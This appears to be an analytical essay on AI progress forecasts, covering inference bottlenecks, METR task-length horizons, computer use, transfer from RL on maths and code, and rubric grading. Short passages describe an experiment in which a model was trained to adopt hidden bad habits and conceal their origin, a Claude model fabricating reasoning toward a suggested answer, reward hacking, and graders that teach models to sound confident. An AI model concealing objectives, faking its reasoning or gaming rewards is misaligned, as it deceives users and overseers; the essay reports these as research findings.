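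Douglas thought people underrated this problem and spoke of "tens of millions of geniuses in a data center", not a doubling of the world's population. He then tried a different calculation, in which an H100 could run a model with 100 billion parameters at perhaps 1,000 tokens a second. Patel had seen a paper that estimated human thought at 10 tokens a second. Each chip would then match the thinking of 100 people, and 100 million chips would match 10 billion, more than are alive today. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least a hundred. Both men acknowledged that the calculation works only if a model's token accomplishes as much as a person's.

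He still considered it "highly likely" that inference would become a severe bottleneck in 2027 and 2028. He thought chip makers would build more factories in response, but with a delay that depended on how seriously they had taken AGI in the preceding two years and whether Taiwan was still producing chips. He expected this to shift the dates only slightly.

RL competes for the same chips, because the model has to generate every attempt it learns from, and generating text uses a chip less efficiently than reading it does. During a chip shortage, a lab would have to choose between serving customers and training the next model. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that once a model can do a lawyer's work, there will be "effectively an infinite number of lawyers", and competition will push their price down towards the cost of compute. If chips were scarce, that cost could be high, and the AI lawyers would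 go to whoever paid most. Douglas could then be right that a drop-in worker will exist by 2027 or 2028, but most offices still couldn't get enough of its time to replace their staff.

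## Long tasks and computer use

Extra compute would bring Douglas's drop-in worker closer only if RL also works on tasks that take hours or days. In May 2025 he described progress to Patel along two axes, the intellectual difficulty of a task and the time it takes. He conceded that progress had so far been demonstrated only on difficulty, but he expected software agents doing real work to provide much more conclusive evidence on longer tasks by the end of the year.

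Most office work is demanding more for its length than for its intellectual difficulty. Checking a year of invoices involves nothing as hard as an olympiad problem, but it takes days, and an early mistake can spoil the work that follows. Bricken's example of the gap between solving hard problems and completing long tasks was Claude's attempts at *Pokémon*, which he found painful to watch. Children finish the game, so no single move can be very hard. He said each new model got further, and he blamed most of the remaining trouble on the way Claude used its memory system.

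### Nines of reliability

Douglas's explanation in 2024 had been that agents lacked "nines of reliability". Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single failure ruins the whole task. Then:

chance of finishing = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 | 7 steps |
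| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

A model that gets 99.9% of steps right is hard to tell from one that gets 99% right when each does a single step, but it finishes a 100-step task more than twice as often. For this reason Douglas thought that useful agents might arrive fairly suddenly. Bricken mentioned a related point about tests from a paper led by Rylan Schaeffer. If a test marks only the whole answer right or wrong, an ability can seem to appear suddenly even though the model had been getting better at each part all along.

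Patel, in *How to Build & Understand GPT-7's Mind*, objected that Douglas seemed to be restating the problem, since this compounding of errors is what makes long tasks hard. Douglas agreed, but he thought the cause was the success rate on short tasks. If he is right, a lab can improve its model's performance on long tasks by making it better at short ones. He also complained that nobody had studied the question properly. Most academic tests consisted of single problems, and even SWE-bench, in which a model tries to resolve real bug reports and requests from software projects, used tasks of less than an hour. He wanted researchers to group tasks by whether they take minutes, hours or days and measure success at each length.

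The formula leaves out recovery from mistakes. Suppose the 99% model corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes. Then only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the model's chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Schulman expected this kind of improvement because he thought stronger models would need very few examples to learn to recover, whereas the models of 2024 got stuck.

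### Why Douglas changed his mind and Bricken did not

By May 2025 Douglas thought the main problem was missing feedback, along with missing context, rather than too few nines of reliability. Bricken still blamed reliability. He thought models could already do much more than most users assumed, given the right tools and a careful prompt. One of his examples was guessing where a photograph had been taken. The journalist Kelsey Piper had got striking results with a long prompt that made the model consider five hypotheses and give each a probability, though Bricken admitted that he hadn't tested how much the prompt helped. Another example was an early internal demonstration of computer use at Anthropic, in which the model planned him a camping trip, checked the weather and found its way around a US government booking site. Bricken thought the model already had the ability, but that obstacles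 such as cookie banners made it unreliable.

Bricken's view implies that any general improvement in reliability should lengthen the tasks a model can do in every kind of work, while Douglas's implies that work without a feedback loop will lag behind, however reliable models become at coding. Patel suspected that much work lacks such a loop, since an employee may get no feedback for a week. Douglas replied by asking whether Patel had ever had a job, and Bricken pointed out that weekly meetings with a manager give employees regular feedback.

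Early measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, seemed to support Bricken's view. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models nearly always succeeded at tasks that take a skilled person under four minutes, and rarely at those that take more than about four hours. It seemed to METR that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

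### Learning to plan further ahead

A year before, in *Reasoning, RLHF, & plan for 2027 AGI*, Patel had asked Schulman how models would get from five-minute tasks to tasks that take an hour, a week and a month, and whether each stage would need ten times as much compute. Schulman agreed that longer tasks would require more intelligence and cost more to train, but he doubted that progress would follow a clean law. He thought there might be "phase transitions", where a model that reaches a certain level can suddenly handle much longer tasks.

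Schulman's reason was that people seem to use the same mental machinery to plan for next month or a hundred years from now. Many RL programs have a discount factor, a number that makes distant rewards count for less and so determines how far ahead the program looks. A person who plans in words has no such fixed limit, and neither does a language model, which can write down a goal for any date and work out what to do today. Schulman offered this only as a possibility for how models might behave.

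Longer tasks are harder to train on, even apart from the resources each episode uses. When Patel raised this in 2025, Bricken answered that people practise a long task by rehearsing the difficult part rather than repeating the whole thing, and he expected capable models to do the same. Douglas thought labs could run many attempts in parallel, but he accepted that some feedback can't be hurried, as when a model that designs biology experiments has to wait for the cells to grow.

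### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is close to what Douglas had asked for in 2024. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement works like this:

1. METR assembles over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check whether each one has succeeded.
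2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It runs the model six times on each task and looks for reward hacking among the successes.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. It reads off the time at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

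Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that the curve uses the logarithm of the human time. With t for the human time, h for the horizon and b for the steepness of the curve, it has this form:

log-odds of success = b · (log h − log t)

When t equals h, the right side is zero, so the odds are even. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two lowers the odds by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

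A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works by itself. Agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes another fault.

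### The newest figures

| Model | Date of METR's figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The two Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a forecaster who had recently joined METR. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. By early March she considered her forecasts for software much too low.

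METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026, with a new task set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the GPT-6 Astra result and for a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Both fit the earlier figures, since at that rate 12 hours would grow to 40 in a little over six months. A 40-hour working week would also match the top of Cotra's January range.

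From 2019 to early 2025, METR had found that the horizon doubled around every seven months, which multiplies it by 3.3 each year. The recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. In the simple model of nines, a task ten times longer requires one more nine of reliability, so the recent pace adds one nine a year. If that pace continued until May 2027, the earlier of Douglas's two dates for a drop-in worker, the horizon would reach about three working weeks, and models would still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

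Steady exponential growth gives little support to Schulman's idea of phase transitions. The trend has become steeper, but no model has jumped from hour-long tasks to month-long ones. But an average over many tasks could hide sudden gains on some of them.

### How far to trust the numbers

The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, because the tests contained few very long tasks and METR had often estimated how long those would take a person. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The new tasks in November were meant to address that problem, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still warns in its full title that capabilities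 "are getting harder to measure".

Choices in the analysis matter too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the correction of a mistake that had inflated the figures. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. In a reanalysis at the end of November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, took account of the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves proved much less stable:

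- A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Counting the people who failed a task raised them by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to better people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are.

Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast based on how quickly models got through the 2-to-30-minute range could be too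 optimistic. Above 30 minutes, the usual assumption fits fairly well.

The largest reservation is that METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have a result that a program can check. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. The November tests included some open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

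### Slips or missing knowledge

METR's results also test the two explanations for why agents fail. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused the failures, a model would have mixed results on nearly every task close to its horizon. With even odds on each attempt, it would get the same result six times in a row on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5⁶).

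This favours Douglas's later view. Most of the failures seem to depend on which task GPT-5 had to do, so something about the failed tasks was beyond it. Bricken could reply that a task may contain one step that the model gets right only 5% of the time, and that making the model more reliable at that step would fix the problem. He might be right, but a lab would then have to find out why the step is hard, which is much the same as finding the missing context or feedback.

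Figures from inside the companies suggest the same thing. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a research task their agents can do with 80% reliability. The estimates are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, or 1/133 and 1/177 of the 26.7 hours that Naam derives from benchmark scores for the best model of September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

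If errors accumulated step by step, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon (log 0.5 / log 0.8 = 3.1). An agent that succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks would then succeed on 50% of 37-minute tasks. OpenAI's agents come close to 50% on tasks several times that long, so many of their failures on short tasks must have other causes. Some of the requests may have been impossible or left out information the agent needed, and making each step more reliable wouldn't fix either problem.

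Naam goes too far in concluding from his comparison that the famous charts are wrong, because METR had itself warned that horizons would differ enormously between kinds of work. His figure of 26.7 hours is also an estimate from other benchmarks, not a METR measurement. When he compared the companies' data with benchmark estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Even so, a horizon of a week does not mean a week of ordinary work.

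### Douglas's forecast for software engineers

In May 2025 Douglas predicted to Patel that sometime between the end of that year and May 2026, software agents would be able to do nearly as much as a junior engineer gets done in a day, which he also described as about two hours of capable work without supervision. He told Patel to hold him to it. Bricken agreed but expected the results to be uneven, because an agent could already save a whole day on standard website code.

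By METR's measure, the forecast came true early. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and even the low end of the confidence interval is more than half a working day. The comparison with a junior engineer also fits fairly well, because METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. METR thinks someone familiar with the project would need less time.

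The result is less clear for real work. The same OpenAI report gives a 23% success rate in March 2026 on research tasks of two to four hours, which is still too low to count as a couple of hours of competent work. Research at OpenAI is probably harder than a junior engineer's assignments, so the figure doesn't refute him. But the two descriptions he treated as nearly the same turned out to be quite different, because agents could do a day's work on a well-specified task before they could be trusted with two hours of the work that came up at the office.

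Engineers and managers also expect a colleague to succeed more than half the time. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Computer use

Office workers spend much of their time in programs built for people. In computer use, a model operates such programs by looking at images of the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. In 2024 Schulman predicted that models would learn to use ordinary websites by sight, so nobody would have to rebuild the web for them. He thought some sites might still add a good text version, because models read text more easily. In May 2025 Douglas said that coding was progressing roughly on schedule and that computer use was somewhat behind, a delay he called temporary.

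Patel wasn't convinced. He recalled a 2007 paper in which researchers trained an n-gram language model on two trillion tokens of text. An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of which words have followed the last few. In retrospect they had the right idea, but language models like today's still required a new kind of network, far more compute and another decade. Patel asked why computer use in 2025 shouldn't be at the same stage, with demonstrations that hardly worked and several discoveries still to come.

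Douglas answered that computer use isn't fundamentally different from software engineering. A model can take in anything a lab can turn into tokens, including images of a screen. Models could already find objects in pictures and reason about difficult ideas. The only difference he saw was that computer use is "slightly harder to pose into these feedback loops" than maths and coding.

He also gave more ordinary reasons for the delay. The labs were short of people and time, and coding was more valuable and easier to improve, so each additional researcher was worth more there. Researchers also like to work on what they regard as intelligent. They respect a model that beats them on the AIME but aren't impressed by one that builds a better Excel model.

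OSWorld, a test that Tianbao Xie and colleagues released in April 2024, gives some idea of who was right. It has 369 tasks in real programs, including a browser, spreadsheets and an image editor. Most take a person a few minutes. After each attempt, a script checks the state of the computer, for example whether a file contains the right values. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time about 12%. On a corrected version of the test, Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and OpenAI 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

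In 2025, computer use was far less than ten years from working on short tasks. This fits Douglas's explanation well, because the scripts in tests like OSWorld provide the kind of feedback he said was a little harder to arrange. The scores don't measure how a model would cope with an afternoon of moving between programs while a manager changes the priorities, the kind of work Patel had in mind.

### The forecasts

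Patel then asked for dates. Douglas gave most of the answers:

| Task | By when | Answer | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select a photo in Photoshop and apply three effects in turn | May 2026 | "Totally" | None |
| Book a flight | May 2026 | "Yeah, totally" | None |
| Click through tax software and fill in the boxes | May 2026 | Yes | Could miss something |
| Do Patel's taxes alone | May 2026 | Not "with a high degree of trust" | One person-month of work at a lab would solve it |
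| Fill in company expense reports reliably | End of 2026 | "Absolutely" | None |
| Do the taxes reliably, including deciding what was a business expense | End of 2026 | Yes | "If someone cares about it" |
| Point out items it is unsure about | End of 2026 | Yes | "Somewhat tricky" to do all the time |

The Photoshop forecast looks plausible in light of OSWorld, which includes tasks in GIMP, a free photo editor. But a high average score across all programs doesn't directly test the forecast.

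Booking a flight shows what a benchmark can miss. Cotra and Narayanan discuss this example at length in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, separates tasks by how much harm a mistake does. A research agent that writes a flawed report has wasted some of the reader's time, but a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing has spent the user's money. He thinks this explains why research tools became useful before shopping agents did. An agent that books the right flight 95% of the time would do very well on a test, but a company that used it for 1,000 trips would get about 50 wrong bookings.

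Narayanan also thinks that agents will have to learn many unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast they can improve. Ajeya Cotra raised the possibility, which Douglas was counting on, that training on games, code and simulated workplaces would carry over to messy real tasks. Narayanan accepted that such transfer would be strong evidence against his view, but he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute alone could make agents reliable enough. Cotra pointed out that outsiders can hardly measure transfer because they don't know what a model was trained on.

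### "If someone cares about it"

That difficulty matters a great deal for the tax forecast. Patel first responded to the condition by saying, "That's not a real prediction." Bricken thought it was, because the task wasn't very hard and somebody only had to "connect all the pipes", for example by giving the model access to the user's accounts. Patel then asked for the probability that a model could do his taxes by May 2026, including the chance that anyone at a lab would care. Douglas described how well the model would do, but he didn't say how likely a lab was to put in the work.

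The missing number can change the forecast completely. Let T be the event that a lab trains a model for taxes, and S the event that the model does them well:

P(S) = P(T) · P(S | T) + (1 − P(T)) · P(S | not T)

Suppose the chance of success is 90% with the training and 10% without it. Douglas's answer is consistent with a lab being almost certain to do the training, which puts the forecast close to 90%, and with a lab having only a 30% chance of doing it, which lowers the forecast to 34%.

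The condition also makes the forecast hard to refute. If no model can do the taxes at the end of 2026, Douglas can say that nobody cared enough, so a failure would count against him only if a lab had clearly tried. To make the forecast testable, he would have had to say in advance how much effort the task required. His estimate of one person-month comes close to this. If a lab put several people on taxes for half a year and still failed, he would have been wrong.

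Douglas's condition implied that a model without tax training would probably fail, so Patel inferred that in a year there would be no general agent that had learned to go beyond its training. Bricken objected. He thought a model could do the taxes, but would need a memory system and access to all of Patel's accounts. Douglas asked how many of America's tax returns Patel himself would get wrong. Patel said he would get the typical one right, and Bricken admitted that he had overpaid his own taxes as a student.

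Patel had the better argument in this exchange. His point was that he could do his taxes without months of practice on thousands of marked returns. It is fair to ask how well people do, and a model shouldn't have to be perfect, but that doesn't answer his point about practice.

Douglas's fallback of training for each task separately may still be affordable. If each task took one person-month, 10,000 tasks would take about 830 person-years, which a large lab could pay for. In 2025, however, the labs apparently couldn't spare one person-month to train a model to do taxes. When Patel asked what they were doing all day, Bricken answered that they had far more obvious projects than people. He was supervising one project for a fellowship programme and had five he wanted someone to take on.

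Epoch AI finds in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and maths, which the labs have deliberately worked on and where a program can easily check the answer. It warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up in the same way.

### A test for taxes

Douglas told Patel in May 2025 that there was "no SWE-bench for a tax eval", and thought governments should build such tests for every kind of office work. Two months later Column Tax, a company that makes tax-filing software, released TaxCalcBench, a set of 51 fairly simple US federal returns for the 2024 tax year. The model receives all the information about the taxpayer and has to work out the completed return, which a program compares with the correct one. The best model got fewer than a third of the returns right. Models misread the tax tables, made calculation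 errors and misjudged who was eligible for a credit.

These results predate the first of Douglas's dates by ten months, so they can't show whether he was right. TaxCalcBench also doesn't test the part that worried Patel most. The model doesn't have to search an inbox for hotel bookings or decide whether the champagne was a business expense, so it could score 100% and still be unable to do his taxes.

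The test does provide a feedback loop for the calculation, and a lab could train on thousands of similar returns. A high score afterwards would show that somebody had cared enough to train a model for the task, which was Douglas's condition, but it wouldn't answer Patel. To answer him, a lab would need to test a model that had never practised tax returns, or at least test a trained model on a return under rules that had changed since its training. US tax rules change nearly every year, and accountants cope by reading the new ones.

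## Work whose quality is hard to check

Office workers write many strategy memos and letters to unhappy clients, which don't have a right answer as a tax return does. In May 2025 Patel asked Douglas whether any public evidence showed that RL on maths and code "generalizes to other domains", or whether the bet was just that models had become smart enough to act as critics in those domains.

Patel's question covers two ways RL could make models better at a field such as law. One is transfer, where a model trained on maths also gets better at law. The other is extension, where a lab finds a way to score legal work and trains the model on the scores. Douglas expects more RL to make models general, which depends on transfer. His fallback, automating work task by task, needs only extension, but a lab would need a grader for every kind of work it wanted to automate. He answered Patel with an example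 of extension, an OpenAI paper on grading medical answers, and gave his evidence for transfer elsewhere in the interview.

### The speakers' evidence for transfer

Douglas relied mainly on his analogy with GPT-4, which outperformed specialised models because its training text was so varied. Applied to RL, the analogy implies that training on a single field produces a specialist, and that ability broadens as a lab adds fields. But GPT-4's training text included contracts, medical advice and business letters, so some of its skill with them came from seeing many examples. A lab that hopes to improve legal work by training on maths needs skill to transfer to a field that the RL didn't cover.

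McGrew made the bolder claim that work on maths improves legal reasoning, but he gave Sequoia Capital no figures for it. He also made an exception for a model's personality, which he called a "thick" problem because people have to put a lot of thought into it. A letter to an unhappy client probably requires both intelligence and personality.

The most concrete evidence was Bricken's interpretability agent, the version of Claude that found a planted flaw in another model. An Anthropic team had trained the flawed model on fake news articles saying that AI models share 52 bad habits. The model adopted the habits, which included putting chocolate in recipes and discouraging people from seeing a doctor, and further training taught it to hide where they came from. Human teams had three days to find the flaw, and one found it in 90 minutes.

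The agent started from the same instructions as the human teams. It could talk to the flawed model and list the hundred internal features most active on any prompt. When it noticed a feature connected with chocolate, it asked the model for a good ingredient for tomato soup, and the model suggested chocolate. In one run it made up an article about Stanford researchers discovering that AIs love giving financial advice. When it then asked the model about volcanoes, the model gave financial advice.

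Nobody had trained Claude for this job, so the agent is an example of transfer. But Bricken didn't say how often it succeeded, and the job gives unusually quick feedback. The agent could test each suspicion by asking the model another question, while a lawyer who has drafted a risky clause has no way to test it so quickly.

### What maths training does for other fields

Some of the best evidence for transfer comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems in two ways, by RL and by having it imitate a larger model's solutions.

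| Test | Before training | After RL on maths | After imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Average of four tests that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

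RL on maths raised every score in the table, while training by imitation badly damaged some of the model's other abilities. Scores on the healthcare exams, the closest thing in the table to a test of professional knowledge, rose by only 2.6 points.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing McGrew's claim. It compared 18 published models with their pre-RL versions on 16 tests. Models trained with RL on maths, code or both gained an average of 11.08 points in maths and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 on questions about law, medicine, finance and general facts. Of the 18 models, 12 did worse outside the fields their RL had covered. Changes in those other fields ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

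The two teams probably disagree partly because they started from different kinds of model. Huan and colleagues used a raw base model, which may fail a test simply because it doesn't answer in the expected form. The model's planning score rose by more than 50 points under both kinds of training, as you would expect if it had mostly learned how to respond to the questions. Hu and colleagues used only models that could already follow instructions, so their models had less to gain from learning how to respond.

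In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 48,000 maths problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. One was the same raw Qwen model, and the other was Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already trained to follow instructions. Both improved at maths, but their scores on many other tests moved in opposite directions. This fits the explanation, though the two models also differ in other ways.

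Better formatting can't account for all of the improvement from RL. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) sorted a 4-billion-parameter base model's mistakes on a maths test before and after RL. Before training, bad formatting accounted for only 1.8 percentage points of its error rate, and faulty reasoning for 26.6. RL on maths reduced the share from faulty reasoning to 19.6 points. The same training raised the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training problems included almost no programming.

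However, even transfer from maths to code is unreliable. A survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), cites experiments in which maths training improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but made coding 3.23% worse. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates minimum accuracies for models trained in one field and used in another. Nine of its twelve pairings beat the original model, and maths was the most useful field to train in.

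The legal evidence is weak both for and against McGrew's claim. Hu and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the models McGrew knew at OpenAI. Some of their baseline scores are suspiciously low. One starting model got 3.26% on PubMedQA, a medical test with only three possible answers, so the test must have measured something besides medical knowledge. McGrew's claim may be true of large models, but the public experiments give little reason to believe it.

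### What carries over

Cheng and colleagues suggest a reason for such mixed results. In their account, RL changes which strategies a model prefers, and the preference spreads to questions that resemble the ones it practised. Let W be the strategies that work on a new question and F the ones that training has favoured most for questions like it. Under simplifying assumptions, and after long training:

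chance of choosing a working strategy = P₀(F and W) / P₀(F)

Suppose a client asks a model whether to sue but leaves out some of the facts. Before RL, the model starts by applying a legal rule 40% of the time, asking for the missing facts 40% of the time and calculating the likely damages 20% of the time. Only asking for the facts is a good start. If RL removes calculation and keeps the other two in proportion, the chance of a good start rises to 50% (0.4 / 0.8). If it removes asking for facts, the chance falls to zero.

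Maths contests could easily have the second effect, because they never reward a request for more information. According to The Transcript Desk, Dubois made a similar point in 2026. A contest problem contains everything needed to solve it, but a consultant has to work out what the question is and find the relevant information before starting to reason. He thinks training carries over between fields that need the same underlying skill, and that being good at contests doesn't teach a model to handle vague requests.

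Admitting ignorance is another such skill. Dubois said a model that is bad at it in one field tends to be bad at it in every field. Training on human-written answers can make this worse. If an answer cites a paper absent from the model's earlier training data, the model learns to cite papers it has no information about. Under RL, the model has to produce the citation itself, almost always gets it wrong, and loses reward. Learning to admit ignorance would help a model in law and medicine even if the training questions came from other fields.

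Results from Surge AI, which sells training data, fit his view. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on six other coding tests. On one of these, the original model's typical failed attempt already passed 86% of the required checks. On the problems it newly solved, the trained model followed the whole specification, tested more than the obvious cases, avoided breaking what already worked and checked its assumptions.

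An office worker needs those habits too. Mehta and colleagues also mention an earlier Surge experiment in which RL on long office tasks, none involving programming, raised a model's score on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. That is transfer between quite different kinds of work, but it ran from office work to code rather than the other way round. Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks are widely useful.

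Training on varied tasks seems to help skills transfer, as Douglas's analogy implies. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that training on a broad mixture of single-step simulated visual tasks carried over to other tasks, while narrow training could teach a default strategy that was wrong elsewhere. Transfer was rarer and more fragile among multi-step games. Hu and colleagues also found that longer training on maths alone widened the gap between maths and everything else.

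### HealthBench and marking by rubric

The medical paper Douglas cited introduced HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and doctors wrote the criteria for marking the model's replies. Douglas compared the criteria to the marking scheme for a short-answer exam, which might give marks for mentioning a certain fact or recommending a certain step.

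Suppose a man writes that his father has chest pain and asks which antacid to buy. A rubric for the reply might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance | +10 |
| Asks about other symptoms | +4 |
| Explains that heartburn and a heart attack can feel alike | +3 |
| Says an antacid will be enough | −8 |

A reply that meets the first and third criteria gets 13 of 17 points, or 76%. If it also says an antacid will be enough, it drops to 5 points, or 29%. A lab can use this score as a reward, just as it would use the result of a unit test, even though good replies would differ in wording.

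Another model can grade the work. Douglas said the paper had found models both "incredible" at the questions and good enough to grade the answers. Judging the second finding requires comparing how often the model agrees with doctors to how often doctors agree with one another, since no grader can agree with both of two doctors who disagree.

His rule was that a model can probably apply a criterion if "an everyday person off the street could do" it. Almost anyone can tell whether a reply mentions an ambulance, but it took a doctor to know that it should. With a rubric, experts spend their time writing the criteria, and a model can then apply them to thousands of attempts. Rubrics also leave things out. A lawyer can list the clauses a contract needs, but it is harder to list what makes those clauses suit a particular client.

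Training a model to grade one kind of answer improves its grading of other kinds unevenly, roughly as Douglas's rule would suggest. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a model trained to judge legal answers, mostly with criminal-law material from Victoria, Australia. The training made it 16.2 points better at judging answers to yes-or-no questions about American housing statutes, but only 4.3 points better on bar exam questions, which involve more complicated facts and several plausible conclusions.

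HealthBench gives Patel evidence that a lab can score medical conversations, but it doesn't show whether RL on maths improved them. High averages can also hide dangerous failures. The survey reports that leading models' average scores doubled within a year, but that worst-case performance was about a third lower and models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context.

### When checking is easier than producing

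Rubrics work only if judging an answer is easier than writing one. Researchers call this difference the generator–verifier gap. When Patel asked how models could learn to write less "slop", Douglas said a lab has to hope for such a gap. For example, it is easier to notice that a program has produced many unnecessary files than to write a good program.

A grader must be much more accurate on hard tasks than on easy ones. Suppose it passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones:

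| Share of the model's answers that are good | Share of passed answers that are good |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

When only 1% of answers are good, most of the answers that pass are bad. RL can still make progress if the grader's mistakes are random, because good answers score higher on average. It can fail when the mistakes are predictable. For example, if the grader passes every confident answer, a confident bad answer always scores 1 while a cautious good one averages 0.9, so training teaches the model to sound confident.

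The gap in difficulty between doing a piece of work and judging it narrows when both take the same knowledge. In one of Bricken's examples, someone gave Claude a cosine calculation too hard for it and said the answer might be 4. Claude wrote out steps that led to 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion. A model grading a calculation it can't do could approve a wrong answer in the same way.

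According to The Transcript Desk, Dubois said models had become better than most people in some fields, which leaves fewer people who can evaluate them. Answers to open-ended requests are also hard to evaluate. An expert can list the bugs in a program once and reuse the list, but there are many good ways to build a website.

Bricken expected that once people could send out a hundred agents at a time, their ability to check the answers would become the bottleneck. He suggested that if 20 of the agents found the same thing, it was more likely to be true. That holds if the agents make different mistakes, but copies of one model tend to make the same ones.

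Douglas also suggested getting around the problem by rewarding the eventual result. "Make money on the internet" requires a hierarchy of complicated behaviour, but success is easy to check from a bank balance. He acknowledged that such a goal has "incredible scope for misalignment", since fraud also makes money. Rewarding results would also suit a sales team better than a legal department, whose best work prevents disputes and so goes unnoticed.

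### Training on a grader's scores

Yin and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward matters. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a check against the right answer or from a reward model that was trained on people's preferences and was never given a right answer.

| Training prompts | Reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
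|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
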